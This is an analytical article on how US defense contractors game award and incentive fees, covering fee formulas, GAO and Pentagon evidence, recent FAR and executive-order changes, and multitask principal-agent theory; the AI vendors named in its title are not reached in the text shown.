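# How contractors game award and incentive fees, and what that predicts for AI vendors paid by results

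## How award fees and incentive fees work

Governments buy a good deal of work that nobody can price in advance with much confidence, such as the design of a new satellite or the repair of an old ship. On these contracts the buyer often makes some of the contractor's profit depend on how the work turns out. An award fee is profit that officials grant at intervals, according to their judgment of the contractor's performance against a written plan. An incentive fee is profit that follows from a formula in the contract, which compares actual cost, delivery or performance with a target. (American officials say "profit" on a fixed-price contract and "fee" where the government reimburses costs. Both words mean money above cost.)

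The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the Department of Defense obligated more than $157 billion through award-fee and incentive-fee contracts between fiscal years 1999 and 2003, including the cost of the work as well as the fees. These contracts made up 4.6 percent of the department's contract actions above $25,000 and 20.6 percent of the dollars. Contractors have had decades to learn how such arrangements work, and auditors and economists have studied them over that time. This record now matters to buyers outside defense too, because some AI vendors are also paid by measured results.

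### Why buyers tie profit to performance

A contractor knows more than its customer about what a job should cost, and only the contractor sees how hard its people are trying. Economists treat hidden costs and hidden effort as separate problems, and the two simplest kinds of contract each address only one.

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price that does not change with what the work ends up costing. The contractor keeps every dollar it saves and pays every dollar of an overrun, so the buyer has to worry about the price but not about whether the contractor is trying to economize. If officials believe a job will cost $100m and agree to pay $108m, while the contractor privately expects to spend $90m, the contractor expects a profit of $18m. When the cost is uncertain, a sensible contractor will ask for extra money to cover the risk.

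A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract works the other way round. The government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee that stays the same whatever those costs turn out to be. Private knowledge that the job is cheap now earns the contractor nothing, but neither does thrift. (Federal law forbids a worse version, cost plus a percentage of cost, under which a contractor would raise its profit by spending more.)

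The older text of *Part 16*, the part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs contract types, places incentive contracts between these two. Officials adjust the contractor's responsibility for costs to suit the uncertainty of the work. In practice, they choose a share ratio, which sets how the government and the contractor split each dollar of saving or overrun.

### An incentive formula worked through

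Take a fixed-price incentive contract with these terms:

- target cost: $100m
- target profit: $8m
- contractor's share of savings and overruns: 30 percent
- ceiling price: $120m

The contractor's profit is then

profit = $8m + 0.30 × ($100m − actual cost)

If the work costs $100m, the contractor earns the target profit of $8m. If it costs $90m, the contractor also earns 30 percent of the $10m saving, for a profit of $11m, and the government pays $101m in all. If it costs $110m, profit drops to $5m and the government pays $115m.

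The government pays cost plus profit, which simplifies to $38m plus 70 cents for each dollar of cost. That price reaches the $120m ceiling when cost reaches $82m ÷ 0.70, or about $117.1m. Contracting officers call this the point of total assumption. The contractor still makes about $2.9m in profit there, but it pays every dollar of cost beyond that point itself. Its profit falls to zero at a cost of $120m, and at $125m it loses $5m.

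A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract uses the same kind of formula, but it has a minimum and maximum fee instead of a ceiling price. When the formula gives a fee outside those limits, the government reimburses allowable costs and pays whichever limit applies. Suppose the minimum is $3m and the maximum $12m, with the other terms unchanged. The formula then operates only between costs of about $86.7m and $116.7m. A contractor that overruns past $116.7m loses no more of its fee, while under the fixed-price version it would have to pay all further costs from almost exactly that point. The two contracts have the same target and share ratio, but only the fixed-price one penalizes further overruns on a job that has gone badly wrong, when the buyer most needs the contractor to control costs.

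The table compares the main contract types on the same job. It assumes that the firm fixed price is $108m, the fixed fee is $8m, and all costs are allowable.

| Contract type | What determines profit | If the job costs $110m | If the job costs $125m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | The agreed price less actual cost | Government pays $108m; contractor loses $2m | Government pays $108m; contractor loses $17m |
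| Fixed-price incentive | The formula, up to the ceiling price | Government pays $115m; contractor earns $5m | Government pays $120m; contractor loses $5m |
| Cost plus incentive fee | The formula, between minimum and maximum fee | Government pays $115m; contractor earns $5m | Government pays $128m; contractor earns $3m |
| Cost plus award fee | Officials' judgment | Government pays $110m plus whatever fee officials grant | Government pays $125m plus whatever fee officials grant |
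| Cost plus fixed fee | A fee agreed at the start | Government pays $118m; contractor earns $8m | Government pays $133m; contractor earns $8m |

The contracts in the three cost-plus rows each carry an estimate of total cost, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless the contracting officer approves. An agency can therefore refuse to fund an overrun, though it may then have to accept unfinished work.

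Settling an incentive fee takes little work. When the contract ends, the contracting officer compares actual cost with target cost, applies the share ratio and modifies the contract to authorize payment. If the contract also has targets for delivery or technical performance, such as a missile's range, officials check those at program milestones. The fee formula depends on the accuracy of both cost figures, and the contractor influences both. The target is negotiated in a process that relies on the contractor's own estimates, and the actual cost comes from its accounts. Under the current regulation, officials may use the ordinary form of the fixed-price incentive contract only if the contractor's accounting system is adequate and they have enough cost information at the outset to set reasonable targets.

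### How officials decide an award fee

An award fee suits work for which officials cannot write objective targets in advance, but it takes much more effort to run. Before the contract begins, the agency writes an award-fee plan that lists the criteria, explains how officials will rate performance against them, and divides the pool of money among evaluation periods, typically six months long. Officials may change the criteria and their weights between periods to redirect the contractor's attention as a program moves from design to testing.

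GAO summarized the usual Defense Department procedure from the military services' handbooks. Officials who watch the work day to day, often called performance monitors, first report on the period that has just ended. Program staff compile these reports into a briefing for the award-fee evaluation board. The board may include engineers, logisticians, lawyers, contracting staff and people from the organization that will use the product, though on major weapons programs its members generally come from the program office. The contractor may submit a self-assessment and brief the board in person. The board then recommends a rating.

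The recommendation goes to the fee-determining official, who usually works outside the program and at a higher level. This might be the program executive officer on a weapons contract, or the garrison commander on a contract for running a base. The official makes an initial decision, and the contracting officer passes it to the contractor, which may appeal to the same official. The official then makes a final decision, and a contract modification authorizes payment. In 2005 the official could also use the final decision to move unearned money into a later period, which gave the contractor another chance to earn it. This practice was called rollover.

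The regulation ties the size of the payment to an adjective describing the contractor's performance. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 16 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) reproduces the scale. The dollar column below is an illustration that assumes $1m is at stake in the evaluation period.

| Rating | Share of the period's pool | With $1m at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100% | $910,000 to $1m |
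| Very Good | 76–90% | $760,000 to $900,000 |
| Good | 51–75% | $510,000 to $750,000 |
| Satisfactory | No more than 50% | Up to $500,000 |
| Unsatisfactory | 0% | Nothing |

A contractor that meets its overall requirements without exceeding any of the significant criteria is rated Satisfactory and loses at least half of the available award fee. The difference between Good and Excellent is whether it exceeded "some" or "almost all" of the significant criteria, and reasonable board members could disagree about that.

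A rating matters more to a contractor when the contract offers little other profit. In 2005, defense rules allowed a cost-plus-award-fee contract to include a base fee, fixed regardless of performance, of up to 3 percent of contract value. GAO estimated that about 60 percent of these contracts had no base fee. The award-fee pool was most often 7 percent of contract value. On many contracts, a board that marked a contractor down was therefore cutting the only profit the contractor could make on the job, which may be part of why boards rarely did so. The median contract paid 90 percent of the available award fee.

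### What the regulation requires after the overhaul

Part 16 has changed twice since 2025, and the changes are still provisional. GSA's *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 16* traces them to an executive order of April 15, 2025, which called for a simpler Federal Acquisition Regulation. The FAR Council, the agencies responsible for the regulation, posted a rewritten Part 16 that September (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). Agencies adopt the new text through "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the codified regulation. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 16* took effect on March 16, 2026. The council formally proposed the rewrite as a permanent rule on September 18, 2026, and comments closed a month later. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* notes that the proposal gave no date for a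 final version.

The rewrite left the main award-fee rules unchanged. Under the current text, published online as *FAR Overhaul*, officials may not pay any award fee if the contractor's overall cost, schedule and technical performance is below satisfactory. They also may not roll over unearned fee, which was already banned before the overhaul. The government sets the amount of the fee at its sole discretion. The head of the contracting activity must sign a finding that an award or incentive fee is in the government's interest. For an award fee, the finding must include an analysis showing that the expected benefits justify the cost of monitoring.

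A second executive order, issued on April 30, 2026, made fixed-price contracts the default. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) told agencies how to carry it out. The head of the agency must now approve a written justification for most large contracts of other types. The threshold is $100m at the Department of Defense, $35m at NASA, $25m at the Department of Homeland Security and $10m at other agencies. Research and development contracts and the development of major systems before production are exempt.

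These exemptions weaken the order's effect on research and development, which accounted for 51 percent of the dollars in GAO's sample. The order should mainly affect services, such as maintenance and base support. GAO found the most contracts in that category, and 23 of the 36 service contracts it sampled relied on award fees alone.

A fixed-price contract can carry an award fee or a performance incentive without any justification from the agency head, provided the extra money depends only on factors other than cost. It is less clear whether the ordinary fixed-price incentive contract with a cost formula is exempt, because the regulation classes it as fixed-price but explicitly exempts only incentives unrelated to cost. In *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), Wiley's lawyers predicted that agencies would use more fixed-price contracts with non-cost incentives. If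 the prediction holds, contractors' profit on federal work will depend more on measures of quality, speed and output, and less on whether they beat a cost target. These contracts are also the natural choice for software and AI services on the commercial market, since agencies must generally buy commercial products and services at a fixed price.

### What counts as gaming

The contractor that finished a $100m job for $90m would have earned the same $11m however it kept its costs to $90m. It may have found a better way to do the work, which is what the formula is meant to reward. But it may also have expected to spend $90m from the start and talked the government into a target of $100m. It may have charged $10m of its engineers' time to another contract, or skipped $10m of testing that no target covered. Or the price of steel may have fallen.

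Gaming means raising measured performance or pay without delivering the result the buyer wanted, whether or not the contractor breaks a rule. Its four kinds leave different evidence and need different remedies.

The contractor does real work but shifts its effort toward what the contract measures and away from everything else, for example by skipping testing. Economists call this multitask distortion. Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation includes rules to limit it. Award-fee criteria should improve the areas that officials rate, "but not at the expense of at least minimum acceptable performance" elsewhere, and any contract with several incentives must include a constraint on cost.

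**Manipulated targets.** A contractor may negotiate an easy target so that ordinary performance looks like a saving, which is called target inflation. It may also hold back good results now for fear that officials will use them to set harder targets later, which is called the ratchet effect. If the contractor keeps a 30 percent share of savings, every $1m it adds to the target cost in negotiation earns it $300,000, the same as saving $1m through better work. Negotiating an easier target often costs the contractor less than improving its work.

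Contractors can **manipulate the data** by altering the record of what happened, without changing the work or the target. Suppose the firm also holds a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract and charges it $1m of labor that belongs on the incentive contract. The firm receives $700,000 less on the incentive contract and $1m more on the other, so it again gains $300,000. If the incentive contract has already passed its ceiling, the gain is the full $1m. A larger share ratio strengthens the incentives to economize and to misreport in the same proportion. Contractors can also manipulate non-cost measures by choosing which tests to report or when to start the clock on a repair.

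Contractors can put pressure on the officials who score them, which matters most under award fees because the score is a matter of opinion. They can do this lawfully in the self-assessment, the briefing to the board and the appeal. The officials have to keep working with the firm, and when the board comes from the program office, a poor rating for the contractor can make the program look bad too. A contractor can benefit from this without threats or bribes by arguing more than the officials have time to answer.

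Gaming overlaps with fraud, which means knowingly deceiving the buyer to get money, but much gaming is legal. Deliberately charging labor to the wrong contract and inventing test results are both fraud. Putting the best engineers on the tasks that count toward the fee is legal, as is bargaining hard over a target after handing over honest cost data. Most distorted effort involves no false statement, so a buyer that relies on investigators and penalties will miss a good part of the problem.

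Some bad results come from the buyer's own choices. GAO found that award-fee plans often emphasized criteria such as management's responsiveness to feedback or on-time delivery of data. A contractor that earns its fee for timely paperwork while the program falls behind for unrelated reasons has met the plan's criteria. It is gaming the plan if it moves people off the program to do the paperwork. The distinction is not sharp, and usually only the contractor knows which it is doing.

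Luck also makes gaming harder to detect. GAO noted that even well-run programs meet technical obstacles and changes in circumstances, and that the department's own actions contribute to the outcome. A contractor can do everything right and still overrun the target cost, or come in under it because a supplier cut its prices. Neither a high fee on a failed program nor a large profit on a low-cost one proves gaming. To prove it, an auditor needs evidence beyond the fee and the final cost, such as the contractor's internal estimate from before the negotiation, its charges to neighboring contracts over the same months, or an independent test of the product.

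## Deciding whether to pay for performance: what the fees have achieved

An official choosing a contract type needs to know whether a performance fee will produce a better result than the same contractor would have delivered without one. Nobody observes both results. Most studies settle for comparing the final cost with the target cost, and that difference has more than one cause:

target cost − actual cost = (target cost − the cost the contractor expected) + (the cost it expected − actual cost)

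The first bracket is padding in the target. The second combines extra effort with luck, and only the extra effort counts in favor of the fee. The contractor's final accounts show only the total, not how much came from padding, effort or luck.

### The incentive contracts of the 1960s

Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, wanted the military to rely less on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. Over the following years, the services moved much of their work to fixed-price and incentive contracts. Two economists doubted that this had saved as much as it seemed to. Frederic Scherer examined the question in *The Weapons Acquisition Process: Economic Incentives*, published at Harvard in 1964, and Irving Fisher did so in *A Reappraisal of the Incentive Contracting Experience* (1968), written for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. Neither could tell how much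 of the apparent savings was real and how much came from setting generous cost targets.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a job will cost $100m whatever the contract says. Under a fixed fee, the contractor can estimate $90m, which helps the program win approval, and the later overrun of 11 percent doesn't reduce its fee. Under an incentive formula, it has a reason to argue for a high target. If it gets a target of $105m, the same job finishes almost 5 percent under target. An analyst comparing the two contracts would see an improvement of about 16 percentage points, even though the job cost the same and the government would owe the contractor a bonus.

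GAO reviewed this literature in 2005, including its own 1987 study of fixed-price incentive contracts, and reported a second reason for doubt. Researchers had repeatedly concluded that incentive fees did not motivate contractors to be efficient, partly because winning the next contract could matter more to them than profit on the current one.

Later figures suggest how much more a contractor can gain from winning production work than from cutting development costs. According to the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2014 Annual Report* (2014), the median contract on a major weapons program earned a margin of 7 percent in development and 13 percent in production. Suppose a firm has a $1bn development contract and a good chance of a $10bn production contract to follow. If it keeps 30 percent of any saving, cutting $50m from development earns it $15m. At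 the median margin, the production contract would earn it $1.3bn. If the cut lowers its chance of winning that contract by even 2 percentage points, the firm loses $26m in expected profit, which is more than it gains from the saving.

Delays in development may also lower a contractor's margin on production later. The department matched the development and production contracts of seven programs and found that each year of development delay was associated with a production margin about half a percentage point lower. Seven programs is a very small sample, and the department could not tell whether officials had lowered the margins on purpose.

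### GAO's 27 incentive-fee contracts

For its 2005 audit, GAO randomly sampled 93 defense contracts, 27 of which had incentive fees but no award fees. Contracting and program officials told GAO that contractors had exceeded the target price, or would exceed it, on 52 percent of those 27.

This is weaker evidence against the fees than it looks. GAO's *Fixed-Price-Incentive Contracts* (2021) describes a proper target cost as the most likely outcome, with an equal chance of an overrun and an underrun. If officials set every target that way, about half of all contracts would overrun even if the fee had made every contractor more efficient, because a good negotiator would have lowered the target to account for the extra efficiency.

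The size of some overruns is harder to excuse. The Navy's contract for the LPD 17, a ship that carries marines and their landing craft, had a target price of $644m. GAO reported a projected overrun of at least 139 percent, which puts the price above $1.5bn. This was a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, so an overrun this large would almost certainly have reduced the fee to its minimum well before the end. A fixed-price incentive contract for test hardware for an Army anti-tank weapon overran its $75m target cost by $20m. The Navy ordered 50 kits to extend the life of its P-3C patrol aircraft and received 13 before the contract ran out of money.

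Incentives for speed did no better on one of the Army's contracts for destroying chemical weapons. After September 11, 2001, the Army attached fees to four milestones because it wanted the stockpiles destroyed sooner. The contractor missed the third, and the program fell more than a year behind. The department blamed unforeseen technical difficulties, which it said no contract language could have influenced. If that is right, the fee could not speed up the work when the Army most needed it to. The program then moved the milestone back 14 months and offered the contractor 80 percent of the fee for meeting the new date.

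GAO identified one contract with significant savings. Officials cut $42m from the cost of an early production batch of the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 missile, and credited a cost model developed on the previous production contract. The buyer knew what the missile should cost before agreeing to the target. It is hard to say how much of the savings came from the fee.

Officials who ran these contracts had a much better opinion of the fees. GAO interviewed contracting and program staff on 92 of the 93 sampled contracts, and from their answers it estimated that fees had improved performance on 77 percent of the department's award-fee and incentive-fee contracts. For award-fee contracts, officials mostly cited greater attention from the contractor's managers, even where the program had missed its goals. They may well have been right about that, but a responsive contractor makes an official's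 job easier whether or not the weapon works, and many of these officials had written or administered the fees they were judging.

The department could not check their opinion because it had no measures for comparing contracts with performance fees to those without, and it did not track how much it paid in such fees.

### The Pentagon's case for formula incentives

Frank Kendall, then the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, tried to fill this gap with a series of statistical reports. The first was the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2013 Annual Report* (2013). Its analysts examined more than 430 development contracts and a similar number of early production contracts from 1970 to 2011. They found no correlation between whether a contract was broadly fixed-price or cost-plus and how much its cost or schedule grew. Kendall said fixed-price contracts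 were not a "magic bullet" for controlling cost, according to Hanscom Air Force Base's *Pentagon releases first annual acquisition report*.

In 2014 the analysts ran regressions on 81 development contracts and 81 production contracts and found that growth in cost, price or schedule did not predict the contractor's final profit margin. Across major programs as a whole, the department was not paying contractors more for doing better, so it had little reason to expect profit to motivate them.

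The analysts then separated contracts with a cost-sharing formula from the rest and found a difference in cost growth. The table gives median cost growth after inflation, with the number of contracts in brackets. Low-rate production means the small first batches of a new weapon.

| Phase | Formula incentive | Award fee, fixed fee and other | Firm fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 14% (33) | 27% (44) | 39% (6) |
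| Low-rate production | −2% (28) | 143% (4) | −0.3% (11) |
| Full-rate production | 25% (2) | No contracts | −4% (38) |

Only the development row has two groups large enough to compare. In that row, the formula contracts had about half the cost growth of the award-fee and fixed-fee contracts, and slightly lower margins. The Department of Defense concluded that contractors respond when a contract states in advance how their profit will depend on cost. Kendall called the usual argument over fixed-price and cost-plus contracts misguided.

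On the two formula contracts in full-rate production, costs grew by 20 and 31 percent, but the price to the government stayed the same on one and fell by 3 percent on the other, because the contractors took losses of 18 and 5 percent. The medians do not show this. The formula did not control cost in either case, but it determined who paid for the overrun, which is useful to a buyer even if the contractor's effort never changes.

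### Why riskier work spoils the comparison

Officials use fixed prices for work they understand, and such work tends to stay near its budget under any contract. The 2014 data show how large this effect is. Fixed-price contracts made up 10 percent of development spending and 73 percent of production spending. Median cost growth, weighted by spending, was 41 percent in development and 11 percent in production.

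Now suppose that contract type has no effect at all, and that every contract simply has the cost growth of its phase. If the department spent equal amounts on each phase, fixed-price contracts would show average growth of

(0.10 × 41 + 0.73 × 11) ÷ 0.83 ≈ 15 percent

and the other contracts would show

(0.90 × 41 + 0.27 × 11) ÷ 1.17 ≈ 34 percent.

The actual figures were 14 and 33 percent. The calculation is rough because medians do not combine the way averages do, but it suggests that the fixed price itself explains very little of the difference. The Department of Defense reached the same conclusion about fixed-price contracts.

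The same objection applies to the result the department did endorse, though the department gave it less attention there. The formula contracts and the award-fee contracts in the development row were at least in the same phase. But federal rules steer officials toward an award fee when they cannot write objective targets in advance, usually because the work is hard to predict. The 44 contracts in the award-fee and fixed-fee group were therefore probably harder jobs than the 33 with formulas, which must account for some of the 13-point difference. Nobody has estimated how much.

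Target-setting biases the comparison in the same direction. Cost growth is measured from the cost that the two sides agreed at the outset, and a contractor with a formula has more reason to negotiate a high one, which makes later growth look smaller. Competition may matter as well. Median price growth in development was 48 percent on contracts for new systems that drew only one bidder, and between 11 and 13 percent on competed contracts and on upgrades bought without competition. This gap is bigger than the one between contract types, and the table does not adjust for competition.

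A later audit, GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017), also found that the analysts had used the total cost of each contract, including parts to which no incentive applied, and that the department had not repeated the analysis in its later annual reports. Yet the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015* (2015) cited the previous year's data in support of using more formula incentives. It concluded that incentive contracts control cost, price and schedule "as well as, or better than, other types", as quoted in Carman and Gibson's *Knowledge, Experience, and Training in Incentive Contracting for the Department of Defense* (2016). The new analysis of causes in the department's *DoD Performance of Defense Acquisition System Annual Report 2016* (2016) dealt with acquisition reforms, the funding climate and operating costs.

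The 2014 result is still the best statistical evidence in favor of incentive fees, and the difference in development is large enough that selection may not explain all of it. A cautious official could reasonably take it as a sign that formulas help somewhat when work is predictable enough to set a meaningful target. It does not show that adding a formula to an unpredictable job would halve the overrun.

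Defenders of the fees also blame the poor results on officials using them badly. Carman and Gibson, who taught at the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, surveyed 1,194 people in program management and 946 in contracting who had taken advanced courses. Both groups said their training and experience fell well short of what incentive contracts required, and people who reported larger gaps also tended to report larger performance problems. The same people supplied both ratings, so the survey mainly shows that their opinions were consistent. By contrast, GAO had estimated in 2005 that 80 percent of contracting officers on incentive-fee contracts thought their training was adequate.

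### Rocky Flats, the favorite success

Supporters of incentive fees often cite Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy expected the cleanup to take about 65 years and cost more than $35 billion. In 2000 it signed a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract with Kaiser-Hill, which would earn more if it closed the site sooner and for less money. Kaiser-Hill finished the physical cleanup in October 2005, about 14 months before the target date, and the whole job cost about $7 billion.

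Comparing the outcome with the 65-year estimate greatly overstates what the fee achieved. The two sides already thought they could finish in about seven years when they signed the contract, so most of the reduction in time came from a new plan and a new view of how much work the site needed. At most, the fee accounts for the 14 months by which Kaiser-Hill beat the target date and whatever the company saved against the target cost. That is still a good result, much better than the department's usual record on large cleanups.

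Rocky Flats also had two features that most weapons contracts lack. Anyone could see whether the buildings were gone. And no production contract would follow at a closed site, so the fee was a much larger part of what the contractor stood to gain. If Scherer was right that future business outweighs profit on the current job, an incentive fee should work best in a case like this. Rocky Flats fits that explanation but cannot confirm it, since it is only one case and people remember it because it succeeded.

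### More incentive contracts, little more evidence

In September 2010, before the statistics were available, the Pentagon launched an initiative called Better Buying Power that told officials to use more fixed-price incentive contracts. Two months later it suggested that negotiations start from an equal split of savings and overruns and a ceiling price of 120 percent of target cost. GAO examined 374 contracts that the department awarded for major programs from fiscal years 2010 to 2019. Fixed-price incentive contracts rose from 17 to 49 percent of the money obligated over that period, reaching $32 billion in 2019. The early figures rest on few contracts because GAO counted only those awarded from 2010 onward, and the share had already reached 50 percent in 2011.

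Most of the growth came from replacing firm-fixed-price contracts, whose share dropped from 57 to 31 percent. The share of cost-type contracts fell by only 6 points. Replacing a firm fixed price with a sharing formula weakens a contractor's motive to economize. The department made the change because it had found that actual costs on most major programs were well below the costs it had negotiated, and it wanted part of the difference back. Lowering the price the government pays is a sensible reason to use an incentive contract, but it has little to do with how hard the contractor works.

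Officials also used incentive contracts to settle disagreements over price. On a $1.3 billion Army purchase of helicopter airframes, the two sides were $100 million apart on a firm fixed price. They reached agreement after switching to an incentive contract, which gave them more room to negotiate. Five of the six incentive contracts that GAO studied closely had sharing terms that could leave the government with more of the risk. Both Army contracts made the government responsible for 80 percent of any overrun, up to a limit. One contracting officer accepted that split because they were confident there would be no overrun, but by June 2020 one of the two contracts was overrunning.

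In shipbuilding, generous terms can reward poor performance. More than 80 percent of the Navy's shipbuilding contracts over a decade were fixed-price incentive contracts, and GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017) examined six of them, covering 40 ships. Of the 11 ships delivered by the end of 2015, eight had cost growth, and one cost nearly 45 percent more than its target. For most of the 40 ships, the Navy had taken on more of the risk than the Pentagon's suggested starting point. It had also added more than $700m in extra incentives to five of the six contracts, which a shipbuilder could earn even if a ship was late and over budget. Some of this money was for things that GAO thought the yards should have been doing anyway.

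The Navy had not measured whether the special incentives worked. It commissioned a study, which its researchers finished in 2018, and in December 2020 it set up a repository that records each incentive, what the shipyard has earned from it and what officials learned. GAO had wanted this kind of record from the whole Defense Department in 2005.

Smaller and shorter contracts looked better. GAO's 2017 audit covered contracts and orders that the department had awarded since fiscal year 2011 and reported as complete by the end of 2015. GAO could compare estimated costs with target costs for 21 that had incentive fees. Officials expected 15 of them to finish at or below target, and all 21 together to cost about 5 percent less than target, a saving of $30m. The worst overrun was 5.4 percent.

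These results support only limited conclusions. GAO warned that the sample could not represent all incentive contracts, and most of the costs were not final. The sample also favored easy work, because its contracts began in 2011 and ended by 2015, which ruled out warships and satellites that take longer to build. GAO had to leave out five more contracts, three of which the government had terminated early. On one Navy contract that ended early, the contractor collected $479,203 for holding a design review on time. The contract had cost $98.5m by the time work stopped, and the Navy never got the system it wanted.

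The largest underrun among the 21 contracts was on a Navy ship-repair contract, which came in 10.2 percent below target on the items that GAO could assess. The cost incentive did not produce that result. The contractor earned the full 4 percent fee at any cost from 10 percent below target to 6 percent above, and lost 50 cents of fee for every dollar outside that range in either direction. It therefore earned nothing extra for coming in below target, and lost a little fee because its savings slightly exceeded 10 percent.

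GAO also asked two contractors how they responded to contracts with several incentives. Neither had a precise method for trading one incentive against another. One saw the technical incentives as a chance to make up for money lost on cost, and the other said its schedule fee had not been a main reason for keeping to the schedule. GAO could not isolate the effect of any single schedule or technical incentive.

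The most convincing benefit in the 2017 audit is that incentive contracts let the government see what the work actually cost, which a firm fixed price can hide. The Air Force suspected that a subcontractor's engine was driving up the cost of a missile, so it bought the engines under a separate incentive arrangement that required cost data. Officials reported savings of more than $104,000 per engine on later batches. On the Patriot missile, earlier fixed-price contracts had cost the contractor 8 to 15 percent less than the negotiated amount. Army officials used those records of actual costs to negotiate incentive contracts for 2014 to 2016 at $860m below the contractor's opening proposals. However, an opening proposal is a weak baseline, and the 2014 contract later seemed likely to overrun its lower target.

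In April 2015 the Defense Department stopped collecting data that might have shown whether incentives worked. A law for fiscal year 2007 had directed it to evaluate this, and for several years the military services reported twice a year on incentives worth more than $50m. Officials told GAO that the reporting was burdensome and that nobody was using the results. In 2021 GAO found that neither the department nor the services had assessed what the growth in fixed-price incentive contracts had achieved, although a senior pricing official said that the necessary information existed.

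The department had said in 2010 that it would measure success by whether fewer programs overran their cost targets. An assessment on that basis would have been of little use, because officials can reduce overruns by agreeing to higher targets.

### The 2026 order

President Trump's Executive Order 14402 changed the choice again in April 2026 by making fixed-price contracts the default. Pentagon analysts found no link between cost growth and whether a contract was fixed-price or cost-plus, which is close to the distinction the order makes. Their statistics therefore give little reason to expect the order alone to reduce cost growth.

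The order still allows fees that do not depend on cost, because an agency can add them to a fixed price without changing who pays for overruns. For example, it could pay a maintenance contractor a fixed price plus a bonus for quick repairs.

It is still unclear whether a fixed-price incentive contract with a cost formula needs the agency head's approval. The answer matters because these contracts accounted for about half the money on the major programs GAO examined. The exemption for development will not cover many of them, since the Pentagon has promoted them mainly for production. Under a strict reading of the implementing guidance, officials would have to justify the one kind of incentive that the department's own data support.

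The order could also produce better evidence than the earlier reforms did, because it requires the agency head to approve cost-type arrangements only above a dollar threshold. The Department of Defense's threshold is $100m, so a $110m contract would need that approval and a $90m one would not, even though the work may be equally risky. Comparing contracts just below and just above each agency's threshold would remove much of the selection problem that spoiled the 2014 figures, unless officials start sizing contracts to stay below it. Agencies would also need to record an independent estimate of each job's cost before negotiations begin, so that analysts can later tell whether a contractor beat its target by saving money or because the target was generous.

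## Choosing what to measure: effort moves to what is counted

An official who decides to use a performance fee must then choose what it will depend on. The main danger is multitask distortion, in which the contractor shifts effort toward whatever the contract measures.

The standard economic account of this problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), starts from the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills on the test instead. Most earlier models gave the worker only one task, so they could not represent this worry. Holmstrom and Milgrom added more tasks and found that the opponents could be right.

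### A bonus on one of two tasks

Suppose the Army hires a contractor to maintain its trucks. The mechanics can repair trucks that have broken down or look for faults that would cause later breakdowns. The Army can count only the repairs. A week of either kind of work is worth $12,000 to the Army. The contract pays a bonus of *b* thousand dollars for each week's worth of repairs.

The contractor would do some of both without a bonus, because it has a reputation to protect and wants the next contract. But each additional week costs it more than the last, and work on one task makes the other costlier too, since both need the same mechanics and workshops. If *x* is weeks of repairs and *y* is weeks of prevention, a simple version of these costs, in thousands of dollars, is

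cost of one more week of repairs = x + ky − 15

cost of one more week of prevention = y + kx − 15

The number *k* measures how strongly the tasks compete. At zero they don't compete at all, and near 1 a week spent on either task makes both harder by almost the same amount. The 15 stands for the contractor's own reasons to do the work.

The contractor adds repairs until one more week would cost as much as the bonus pays. It adds prevention until one more week would cost it anything at all, because nobody pays for prevention. Setting the first cost equal to *b* and the second equal to zero gives

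x = 15/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

y = 15/(1 + k) − kb/(1 − k²)

When *k* is positive, the bonus raises repairs and lowers prevention. The Army loses *k* weeks of prevention for every week of repairs it gains. The table shows the results for *k* = 0.5. Its last column subtracts the contractor's extra costs but leaves out the bonus, which only moves money between the Army and the contractor.

| Bonus per week of repairs | Weeks of repairs | Weeks of prevention | Value to the Army | Joint gain over no bonus |
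|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | $240,000 | – |
| $6,000 | 18 | 6 | $288,000 | $24,000 |
| $12,000 | 26 | 2 | $336,000 | $0 |

If repairs were the contractor's only task, the best bonus would be $12,000, which is what a week of repairs is worth. When the contractor also handles prevention, the best bonus is half that, $6,000. A $12,000 bonus would then produce no net gain, because the Army would get $96,000 of extra work that costs the contractor an extra $96,000. Prevention would also almost stop.

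For costs of this form, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result becomes

best bonus = (B₁ − kB₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Here B₁ is the value of a unit of measured work and B₂ the value of a unit of unmeasured work. The term rσ² combines the contractor's dislike of risk with the noise in the measure. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If the tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus approaches zero as *k* approaches 1, even if the measure is perfectly accurate. If prevention were worth $30,000 a week and *k* were 0.5, the formula would give a negative bonus, so the Army would want to discourage repairs. But a contractor can usually lower its own count easily, so the Army's best practical choice would be to offer no bonus.

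### When competition for effort matters

The result is most extreme when effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a homeowner who hires a builder to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to put all effort into speed. With no bonus, the builder still does a reasonable amount of work and is willing to divide it however the homeowner wants. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum.

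This may explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial work is more standardized and the buyer can specify and check its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged another possible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline.

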